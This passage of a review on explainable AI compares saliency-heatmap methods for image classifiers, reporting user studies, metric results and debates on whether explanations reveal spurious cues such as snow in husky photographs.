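| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 3.4 |

People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any other method, and Grad-CAM came second. With Integrated Gradients, their accuracy was close to guessing, as it had been with heatmaps in the caption experiment. Yet people using Integrated Gradients reported the highest confidence, about 77%, compared with 76% for CRP. People rated the fine-grained heatmaps of Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest and CRP as the least clear. Achtibat and colleagues think the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants.

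This is good evidence that concepts can help people answer a specific question about a model, but weaker evidence that they help people find unknown faults, because the participants knew they were looking for a border. CRP also gives people information that ordinary heatmaps do not contain, so the benefit cannot come from the display alone.

### Concepts, text and sketches since 2025

CRP leaves viewers to name the concepts themselves. Later methods supply the names using language models or models trained on images and text. *TextCAM* (2025) adds a description to a class activation map. It generates the text from the weights that the map assigns to the network's channels, so the map and the description are based on the same weights.

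*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) divides a heatmap into named parts such as "yellow beak". A language model lists visual attributes for each class, and a segmentation model locates them in photographs of that class. For each attribute, ConEx averages the network's responses to image regions that show it and subtracts the average for regions that show other attributes. ConEx uses the resulting vector to map where the attribute appears in a new photograph. Multiplying this map by LRP's relevance keeps only the places where the attribute is present and the network used it.

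In a study of ConEx and two earlier concept methods, ACE and MCD, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, compared with 20% for guessing. The study did not include ordinary heatmaps for comparison or test whether people could predict what the network would do. Of the two studies, only the one by Achtibat and colleagues tested whether concepts help people understand a model better than a plain heatmap does.

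*FaCT* (2025) is usefully designed to separate the effect of the overlay from that of the concept. Its survey, which 38 people completed, showed each of 200 concepts as ten example images, with or without the important pixels highlighted. No participant saw both versions of the same concept, so their answers about one version could not influence their answers about the other.

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) replace the heatmap with a line drawing. For a face that the network classifies as surprised, the drawing might emphasise the raised eyebrows and open mouth. They report that people interpreted the sketches faster than heatmaps, and that the sketches helped laypeople diagnose skin lesions more than heatmaps did.

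### When a clearer display misleads

Zhang and colleagues say openly that the sketching steps go beyond the original network. The program adjusts the strokes to minimise

$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - \lambda_t \cos(z_s, z_y) + \lambda_\kappa \kappa.$$

The vectors $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ represent the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label, $\kappa$ measures how curved the strokes are, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. The second term favors sketches that resemble the predicted label. If the network mistakes a yawn for surprise, this term pushes the drawing toward looking surprised. Viewers may then find the wrong prediction more convincing than they would with a vague heatmap.

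Named concepts carry a similar risk. ConEx filters its concepts partly by how well they cover the object, so it might discard "snow" as a concept for huskies. The explanation could then highlight a dog's ears and eyes even though the network had recognised the dog by the snow. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts that make sense to people may reduce the influence of misleading background features. But if the network itself still relied on the background, the explanation would hide that fault. ConEx achieves better average deletion and insertion scores than the ordinary heatmaps it was compared with, but these averages do not show how it would perform on a classifier with such a fault.

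Even simple cleaning can have this effect. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their clean-up operations to heatmaps from methods including Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Removing the specks from a Guided Backpropagation heatmap might leave a neat outline of a bird that has almost nothing to do with what the network learned.

Sundararajan and colleagues recognise that people may ignore a cluttered picture, but that highlighting only what experts already consider important encourages confirmation bias and hides the cases where the model reasons differently. However, the caption experiment showed that a cluttered or vague heatmap does not prevent misplaced confidence.

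A fair test of a new display would therefore include explanations that people ought to reject, such as heatmaps from a network with random weights. If the display only makes heatmaps more persuasive, people will accept more good ones and more bad ones. The border study comes close to this design, although it varied the network's behaviour rather than the explanations' accuracy. People with CRP said yes more often than people with Grad-CAM when the border mattered and less often when it did not, so CRP did more than make them more likely to agree.

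Sundararajan and colleagues also suggest giving users a slider to control how much of the attribution they see. A developer could use it to bring out faint features like the notch in the retinal image, but a doctor expecting to see a haemorrhage could move the slider until little else was visible.

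## Whether the different measures agree

Experiments so far have mostly found that deletion and overlap scores are only weakly related to people's performance, or that better scores go with worse performance. If the scores did predict performance, they could serve as the standard, since they cost much less than studies with people, and much of the dispute about how to judge a heatmap would end.

### One experiment with all three families of measures

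Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME using questionnaires, task performance and mathematical metrics. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology because these graduates may have to assess models at work. About half had no experience with saliency heatmaps. The paper gives the final sample as 168 in one place but 166 in its analyses.

Each participant saw heatmaps from only one method. In each of 12 trials, they looked at three ImageNet photographs of one class, along with heatmaps for the ResNet50 network. They estimated what percentage of that class the network classifies correctly, then judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. In their preregistration, the researchers predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best, because they thought people perceive edges more readily than surfaces. They later found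 the literature on this more mixed than they had thought and treated the question as open.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

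Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than Guided Backpropagation users, by 2.2 points, and LIME users, by 3.2 points. On single photographs, they did significantly better than LIME users but not significantly better than Guided Backpropagation users. A questionnaire on trust and satisfaction would therefore have missed the Grad-CAM users' advantage in performance.

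That difference is small, and nobody did very well, since guessing would give 50% wrong predictions. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show whether any helped. Someone who ignored the heatmaps and gave the same sensible estimate every time might have done about as well. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may also come from the display. Its heatmaps appeared over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's appeared over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation's appeared without one, although everyone could see the original photograph just above. Kares and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect may be small.

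The seven metrics favoured a different method. Three of them were deletion, insertion and the energy score for overlap with marked objects. A fourth, monotonicity, measures how closely the heatmap's values correlate with the class probability as pixels are inserted. Average sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, and entropy and sparseness are both meant to measure how concise the heatmap is.

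| Metric | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | lower | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
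| Energy | higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, and Grad-CAM, the method that helped people most, scored best on two. If the best method on each metric were chosen at random from the three, Grad-CAM would come first on 2.3 metrics on average. Three methods are far too few for a serious test, but these results give no sign that the metrics predict which method will help people.

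One of Grad-CAM's two wins, on sparseness, is also doubtful. Entropy and sparseness rank the three methods in opposite orders, even though a low value on either is supposed to mean a concise heatmap. Grad-CAM's broad blobs seem unlikely to be more concise than thin edges. If high sparseness means that importance is concentrated in a few pixels, the two metrics agree, and Guided Backpropagation wins five of the seven.

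### The winner is a method that failed the randomisation tests

Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. Later work disputed this, but the result is still a good reason not to conclude from the method's four wins that it reveals what a network has learned. None of the seven metrics measures whether a heatmap depends on the learned weights.

Guided Backpropagation's deletion score was about half that of the other two methods (lower is better), but this may overstate the quality of its heatmaps. Their highest values lie mostly along edges, so the evaluator blackens the edges of everything in the photograph first, and the class probability may fall just because the picture looks strange. The method also had the worst insertion score of the three, which is consistent with this explanation.

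Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may be the better choice for regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most. They add that other studies have found Grad-CAM more faithful, and they call the evidence inconclusive. The randomisation results also count against this suggestion, because an auditor above all needs a heatmap that would change if the network had learned something else.

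### Which metrics tracked performance

A metric might be bad at choosing between methods and still be good at telling which heatmaps from one method are helpful. Kares and colleagues tested this separately for each method and metric, which made 21 tests. In each they fitted the model

$$E_{pt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m_t + u_p + \varepsilon_{pt}.$$

$E_{pt}$ is the error in participant $p$'s accuracy estimate in trial $t$, $m_t$ is the average metric score of the three heatmaps in that trial, and $u_p$ accounts for differences in skill between participants. The last term is the residual. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how the error changes as the metric score rises.

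Twelve of the 21 coefficients were significant, but only five had the expected sign:

| Metric | Better scores went with better estimates | Better scores went with worse estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Guided Backpropagation, LIME | none |
| Energy | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | none |
| Entropy | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Insertion | none | LIME |
| Monotonicity | none | Guided Backpropagation |
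| Sparseness | none | Guided Backpropagation, LIME |
| Average sensitivity | none | Grad-CAM, LIME |

Deletion and energy were the only metrics without a reversed result. For Guided Backpropagation, the coefficient for deletion was 43.4, so heatmaps that scored 0.05 worse were associated with errors about 2.2 points larger, as much as the gap between Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. If sparseness has the wrong sign, its two results change from reversed to expected, making the count seven expected and five reversed.

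Deletion did reasonably well within a method but badly between methods, because it ranked Guided Backpropagation best by a wide margin. Insertion did well between methods, ranking Grad-CAM best, but among LIME's heatmaps, better insertion scores went with worse estimates. A researcher choosing a method needs the comparison between methods, so a measure that works only within one method doesn't help.

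### Twenty-one tests on twelve classes

If no metric had any effect, about one of the 21 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Twelve were significant, which is too many to dismiss them all as flukes of multiple testing. The number of classes is a bigger problem than multiple testing.

Each group contained about 55 people, who gave about 660 estimates. But everyone saw the same 12 classes, so each metric took only 12 different values per method. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between classes. Suppose the network classifies 40% of the images in one class correctly and most people guess 75%. Nearly everyone will be off by about 35 points, whatever the heatmaps look like. If the object in that class is also small, its energy score will probably be low, and the results from 55 people will seem to show that low energy leads to bad estimates.

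With one point per class, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, no matter how many people contributed to each point. Some of the 12 results might pass that test, but probably not all. A result that appears for two methods isn't really a replication either, because the classes were the same and small objects would tend to get low energy scores with both methods.

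The reversed results are as open to this doubt as the expected ones. Kares and colleagues speculate that more sensitive heatmaps help because people can see how the heatmaps respond to small changes, but participants never saw two versions of the same photograph. It seems at least as likely that the classes with sensitive heatmaps were easier to estimate for some other reason. The experiment is rather poor evidence about which metric is best, though it is good evidence that nobody should yet use these metrics in place of people.

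### Overlap scores and accepting or rejecting a label

Earlier studies had found weak links using simpler analyses. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 laypeople a network's top label and confidence for each photograph, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. About half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest photographs of dog breeds.

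Nguyen and colleagues correlated the accuracy of people's answers with the heatmaps' scores for overlap with a box around the object, using 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection. The correlations were highest for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, at 0.22 for IoU (about 5% of the variation) and 0.21 for the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both collections, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often answered correctly when the heatmap missed the object almost completely, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

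These figures probably understate the true link, since only about two people judged each heatmap. If $R$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that would reappear with new participants, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}.$$

With $R = 0.2$, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.22. Using only correctly classified photographs also leaves out cases where people have to catch the classifier's mistake, when a heatmap might matter most.

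Results from another group of participants show why a strong link was unlikely on this task. This group saw heatmaps from a separate network that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture and has no connection with the classifier. Over all the ImageNet images, including some altered to fool the classifier, its members were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM users and 72.4% for people who saw only the label and the confidence. If a heatmap unrelated to the classifier works about as well as Grad-CAM, performance hardly depends on how faithful the heatmap is, so even a perfect measure of faithfulness could not predict performance.

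### Deletion and learning to predict a network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the three prediction experiments that Müller used to show how much the task matters, and reported them in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They also tested whether deletion scores could have predicted the results. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of about 240 in each experiment.

Participants studied images with the network's predictions and heatmaps, five at a time, then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Taking the heatmaps away for the test matters, because a heatmap can give away the predicted class without teaching anyone how the network works. Colin and colleagues divided people's accuracy by that of a group that had trained without heatmaps:

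$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct after training with heatmaps})}{P(\text{correct after training without})}.$$

A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, Grad-CAM users averaged 82.5% over the three tests and people without heatmaps 61.6%, which gives 1.34. The scores for all six methods were:

| Method | Husky or wolf | Two kinds of leaf | Two kinds of fox |
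|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Plain gradients tied for worst among the real methods on the huskies and for best on the leaves. A metric that ranks the methods in one fixed order could not have predicted both results. No method helped significantly on the foxes.

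Colin and colleagues found at best a weak relation between deletion and utility, and possibly a negative one. In the two experiments where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. They suggest that focusing on faithfulness may make heatmaps less useful, which they call alarming. The evidence for this is thin because each experiment has only six data points, one per method, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant.

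Still, this result is harder to dismiss than that of Nguyen and colleagues. On the huskies and the leaves, people did worse with the control heatmaps, which marked whatever stands out in the picture, than with any real method, so performance depended on the heatmap. People were also trying to learn how the network behaves, and a measure of faithfulness should be most useful for that task.

Colin and colleagues had more success with a different automatic score, which measures how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes look. Heatmaps became less useful as this similarity increased, and every method had a high similarity score on the foxes. These results fit Müller's explanation that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Researchers could use the score to identify pairs of classes for which heatmaps will probably not help, but it is less suited to choosing the best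 method.

### Scorers trained on human ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues trained their PASTA-score directly on people's judgements. Twenty-four annotators, trained with a psychologist's help, rated about 21,100 explanations from 20 methods, 14 that produce heatmaps and six that produce lists of concepts. Five annotators answered six questions about each explanation, which gave 633,000 ratings. The questions included whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the class and whether it was easy to understand.

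To score a heatmap, a pretrained model for images and text turns the photograph with its overlay into a list of numbers. A small network then predicts the rating from these numbers and the class label. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested it on images and methods that it had not seen in training. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 E_{ij}},$$

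where $O_{ij}$ is how often the scorer gave rating $i$ when the annotators' most common rating was $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The best version of the scorer reached 0.47 on the question about matching one's own explanation, compared with 0.85 for a single annotator. On ease of understanding, the figures were 0.24 and 0.73. The human figures are probably somewhat too high, since each annotator's own vote helps decide the most common rating. Even so, the scorer is far from able to replace a panel of annotators, particularly for judging ease of understanding.

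The PASTA-score disagrees sharply with the metrics about Guided Backpropagation, which scored 1.85, compared with 3.15 for Grad-CAM and 3.11 for RISE. Kazmierczak and colleagues say this ranking is consistent with an earlier benchmark of how closely heatmaps resemble human ones. Both rank Guided Backpropagation last, but the earlier benchmark put RISE clearly ahead of Grad-CAM.

In another test, they changed how RISE weights its random masks:

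$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{class}}.$$

Ordinary RISE uses only the class probability $S_{\text{class}}$, so $\lambda = 0$. With a small share of the PASTA-score, the heatmaps became slightly more precise. With $\lambda = 1$, they highlighted some areas that the original heatmap had not and left out some that it had. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such an explanation ignores the model's true behaviour.

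The score has the same weakness when nobody is optimising for it. The scorer is given the picture and the label but no information about the classifier, so it would give map B the same rating whether the classifier relied on the ears or on the snow. Kazmierczak and colleagues checked faithfulness when they used the score to pick the best of several methods for each image. The selected heatmaps had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 over all methods. They conclude that better ratings need not reduce faithfulness, but both figures are so close to zero that there was little faithfulness to reduce.

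A scorer that reproduced ratings exactly could still miss differences in performance. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, ratings did not distinguish the three methods, so such a scorer would have missed Grad-CAM's advantage.

Two studies of other kinds of explanation also found that people's ratings are hard to predict from metrics. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven metrics with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to decide differently. The correlations varied in size and direction between datasets, and combining the metrics did not predict ratings reliably either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts judged explanations made with Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with how clear the explanations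 seemed or how confident the analysts were, and analysts tended to be less confident when explanations were shorter. Neither study tested heatmaps, but their results make it less likely that the problem is limited to images.

### Bad proxies or different qualities

One reading of these results is that the metrics are poor measurements. Deletion scores depend on what fills the deleted pixels, and Tomsett and colleagues found that metrics rank methods differently from image to image. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, different methods scored best on insertion and deletion, although both are supposed to measure faithfulness. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) found that overlap scores emphasise different properties of a heatmap depending on the type of metric, the threshold and the form of the human reference. Scores that depend this much on their settings would correlate weakly with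 performance even if faithfulness or overlap were exactly what people needed.

The other interpretation is that the metrics may be fine and researchers are wrong to expect them to correlate with user performance. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept user performance as a test of faithfulness, so they would not count a deletion score's failure to predict it as a fault. People may be unable to use an accurate heatmap because it doesn't show what the network recognised, or they may not need it because they can already see the bird.

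This defence works well for tasks about the image, such as naming a dog breed, because there is no reason to expect deletion scores to predict how well people do them. It works less well when the task is to predict the network's behaviour, as in the experiments by Kares and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues. If one heatmap represents the network more accurately than another and people can read both, those who see the more accurate one should predict the network better, at least when the difference is large. Anyone who still expects no link between deletion scores and people's predictions has to explain why users should care about a high deletion score.

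In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how large the difference has to be, though on line graphs instead of photographs. They invented a classifier that sorts graphs into two classes by a known section of the line, so they could make highlights that were exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. They assigned each of 200 people to one level of correctness. The participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answer for 20 more.

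People did worse with highlights that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Correctness therefore affects how well people do, but not proportionally. Two attribution methods that differ a little in faithfulness may be equally useful. If so, a study comparing them will find no correlation between faithfulness and usefulness, however good its metric.

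Baer and colleagues also point out that studies of real attribution methods cannot isolate the effect of correctness, because the methods differ in appearance and complexity too. For example, Grad-CAM may have helped people despite its mediocre deletion score because its blobs are easier to read than edges.

### An experiment that could decide between them

The experiment on line graphs could not test the metrics because it had no trained network to run a deletion score on. A version with images could test them. Researchers would train classifiers to rely on planted evidence, such as the thick border that Achtibat and colleagues used, and confirm that each classifier depends on it. A program would then draw heatmaps in the same style, each correct to a known degree. The incorrect part should sometimes fall on the main object and sometimes on the background, so that faithfulness and overlap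 with human expectations vary separately.

The researchers would first compute deletion, insertion and the other metrics for these heatmaps, which needs no participants. Then people would use the heatmaps to predict the classifier's output for new images, with one group working without heatmaps. The results could be read like this:

| Do the metrics follow the known correctness? | Do people's predictions follow it? | Conclusion |
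|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The metrics are bad proxies, and a better one might work |
| Yes | No | The metrics measure faithfulness, but people cannot make use of it |
| Yes | Yes | Earlier studies were too small or compared heatmaps that were too similar |
| No | No | The metrics are bad, and fixing them would not make them predict performance |

The study would need many more than 12 classes and an analysis that allows for differences between them. It would also need many participants at the upper levels of correctness. Baer and colleagues had about 50 in each group and could not tell whether 85% correctness was worse than 100%, and competing attribution methods may well differ by less than those 15 points.

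## Whether a good heatmap should match what people expect

Researchers also disagree about whether a heatmap should look right to people, and even a metric that perfectly predicted what people learn from heatmaps would not settle this. If a model relies on the wrong evidence, an accurate heatmap should look wrong. Researchers who choose attribution methods by how sensible the heatmaps look may therefore favor methods that hide the faults developers want to find.

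Map A of the husky photograph highlights the snow, which looks strange but is accurate. Map B, which highlights only the dog, would probably get better ratings, but a developer who believed it might release a classifier that fails on huskies indoors.

Bayes' rule gives the amount of reassurance that a sensible-looking heatmap should provide. Let $f$ be the share of classifiers that have a fault, $q$ the chance that a faulty classifier's heatmap looks wrong, and $e$ the chance that a sound classifier's heatmap looks wrong. Then

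$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{heatmap looks right}) = \frac{f(1-q)}{f(1-q)+(1-f)(1-e)}.$$

With $f = 0.2$, $q = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, a heatmap that looks right lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 3%, and one that looks wrong raises it to 69%. The probability stays at 20% if a method always highlights the animal ($q = e = 0$), or if it highlights odd things equally often for faulty and sound classifiers. Developers need a high $q$ and a low $e$, but a plausibility score is lower for every heatmap that looks wrong, so a low $q$ improves the score as much as a low $e$ does.

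### The students who noticed the snow

The husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is the best-known case in which a surprising heatmap helped. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 of the 27 students mentioned snow as a possible cue, up from 12, and only three still trusted the classifier.

The ten photographs included a husky in snow that was misclassified as a wolf, and a wolf without snow that was misclassified as a husky. Students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority judgment was used. Before seeing the explanations, students who suspected the snow also guessed at other patterns. Afterwards, almost all the students named the snow, with much more certainty.

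Since 12 students had already thought of snow, the heatmaps partly confirmed a suspicion. The students also answered the same questions about the same photographs twice, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe no group that did so without heatmaps. Some of the improvement may come from the second look, though that alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 25.

LIME highlighted the snow, but the students had to know that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to repair a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its accuracy was 94.0% on its original test set but only 57.3% on websites they collected later, partly because it relied on message headers and authors' names. Crowd workers with no machine learning expertise read the explanations and marked words the classifier should ignore. After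 three rounds of marking and retraining, which took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier, the new classifiers did much better on the websites.

In both experiments, people used their expectations to judge the model. If LIME had shown only words people expected, the workers would have had nothing to delete.

### Faults that nobody had mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal faults that people do not already suspect. They describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but the engineer does not know that the tag matters.

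They planted such faults in networks for X-rays of hands and knees and for photographs of dogs. During training, the images of one class carried a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class, and measured how often the answer switched:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{answer was not } j \text{ without it}).$$

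Here $j$ is the class that carried the signal in training. They counted a network as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with a reference that highlights only the tag. A faulty network's heatmap should resemble this reference and a sound network's should not. On their measure of visual similarity, 1 means identical:

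| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the heatmaps matched the tag about equally well whether or not the network used it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little. These scores are not probabilities, but they suggest that $e$ can be nearly as high as $q$, in which case a surprising heatmap is no more informative than a plausible one. The background blur was even harder to reveal reliably, whichever method was used.

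The engineer might also look only at images without a tag. On these, heatmaps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The figures alone hardly prove this, because their rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps did differ. But a person would have to recognise the difference as a sign of a fault, and two sound networks might also produce different heatmaps.

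They therefore tested 200 people as well, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some had a warning about possible false cues and others did not. The median ratings were:

| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
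| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores for concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty classifier. The heatmaps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty classifier 3, one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and such mild doubt might not stop a release. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier, and TCAV tests only concepts that someone has thought to name.

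The husky study and this one conflict less than they seem to. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect that a model relies on a visible cue to examine images that contain the cue and to explain the class it indicates. Ribeiro and colleagues showed students photographs with snow, including one of a husky that the classifier called a wolf, whereas a developer with thousands of photographs may not open the ones that contain the cue.

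In a reply titled *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that heatmaps contain more information about hidden faults than these similarity scores suggest. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which highlight a planted stripe exactly when a network relies on it, and others made of noise. On images without the stripe, the similarity between faulty and sound networks' heatmaps was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise. The score barely distinguishes the two, so it is a poor basis for concluding that heatmaps cannot reveal a fault.

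Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to tell from a heatmap whether it came from a faulty network. For each type of fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple synthetic shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test. The second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 84% to 90% on images that belonged to the affected class but did not contain the planted signal.

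These results show that the heatmaps contain the information, but not that people can use it. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot perceive the signs. Their second classifier also learned from labelled heatmaps of networks with the same fault, and a developer facing an unknown fault has no such heatmaps.

The simple case against plausibility assumes that a faithful heatmap of a faulty model will look wrong, so hidden faults weaken it. The heatmap does look wrong when the model relies on snow, but it may not when the model relies on a blurred background or a camera's noise. If a faulty dog classifier relied on collars, its heatmap would be centred on the dog, and few people would object to it.

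### The same segments for people and a network

People's expectations could still be a fair guide if good models usually need the same evidence as people. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* by giving people and a network the same small segments of photographs. They used 60 photographs, 20 each of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields).

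Each segment left the most important 5% of a photograph visible and covered the rest in black. Two kinds of segment came from an earlier group of 25 people. One was based on where an eye tracker recorded them looking while they classified the photographs, and the other on the areas they outlined as most relevant. The other two came from heatmaps for a ResNet-152 network, one made with Grad-CAM and one with XRAI, which divides an image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients values.

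In the first experiment, 24 people read the name of a class, saw a segment and decided whether the two matched. Wrong names were often easy to reject, since a scrap of desert looks nothing like an office. The second experiment therefore used only close alternatives, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse, with 24 new people. In the third, 32 people who had just done one of the first two experiments rated from 1 to 10 how well each segment depicted its class. Last, the network classified the segments itself, choosing from 365 classes. The table gives people's errors in the second experiment and the number of segments, out of 20, for which the network had the right class among its top five:

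| Source of the segment | People's errors, objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | People's errors, landscapes | Network correct, objects | Network correct, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 7 | 1 |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 16 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 6 | 3 |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 10 | 0 |

People and the network had largely similar results with the two attribution methods. Both did better with XRAI on objects, where Grad-CAM often showed the foot of a lighthouse or windmill instead of the more distinctive top. Both did better with Grad-CAM on landscapes. For the network, however, that difference was three photographs against none, and for people it was significant in the first experiment but not the second. People's ratings followed the same pattern, averaging 8.6 for XRAI and 6.7 for Grad-CAM on objects, but 5.7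 for XRAI and 7.0 for Grad-CAM on landscapes.

The participants and the network disagreed about the segments that came from people. Participants did about equally well with gaze and drawings, whereas the network recognised 16 objects from drawings but only seven from gaze. Müller and colleagues suspect that the gaze segments, which were often scattered blobs with sharp edges, confused the network but not the people. If so, the disagreement arose partly from how the segments looked, and we can infer little from it about which evidence the network needs.

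The results for indoor scenes are harder to interpret. XRAI tended to pick chair seats, table legs and dark computer screens, which people found difficult to identify and rated 4.5 on average. The network could not recognise any indoor scene from 5% of the photograph either. When Müller and colleagues enlarged the segments, XRAI's were the most useful to the network once they covered about a quarter of the image. With more than 30% visible, the network's top five guesses included the right class about 90% of the time. People saw only the small segments, so nobody knows whether the larger ones would have helped them as much. But a researcher who rejected XRAI because of its ratings would have lost the method that best found what this network needed in indoor scenes.

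The drawings give more support to plausibility, because the network recognised more objects from the areas people had drawn than from the areas its own heatmaps ranked highest. For lighthouses and windmills, a map that people would expect may therefore be a better guide than a Grad-CAM heatmap to evidence the network can use.

This is still weaker than showing that the network uses that evidence on a whole photograph. The experiment tested whether a segment was enough for a correct answer, and a photograph that is 95% black is as unfamiliar to a network as the damaged images in deletion tests. Müller and colleagues also used an ordinary network with no planted fault. The husky classifier would presumably have done badly with an outline of the dog, because most of its score came from the snow.

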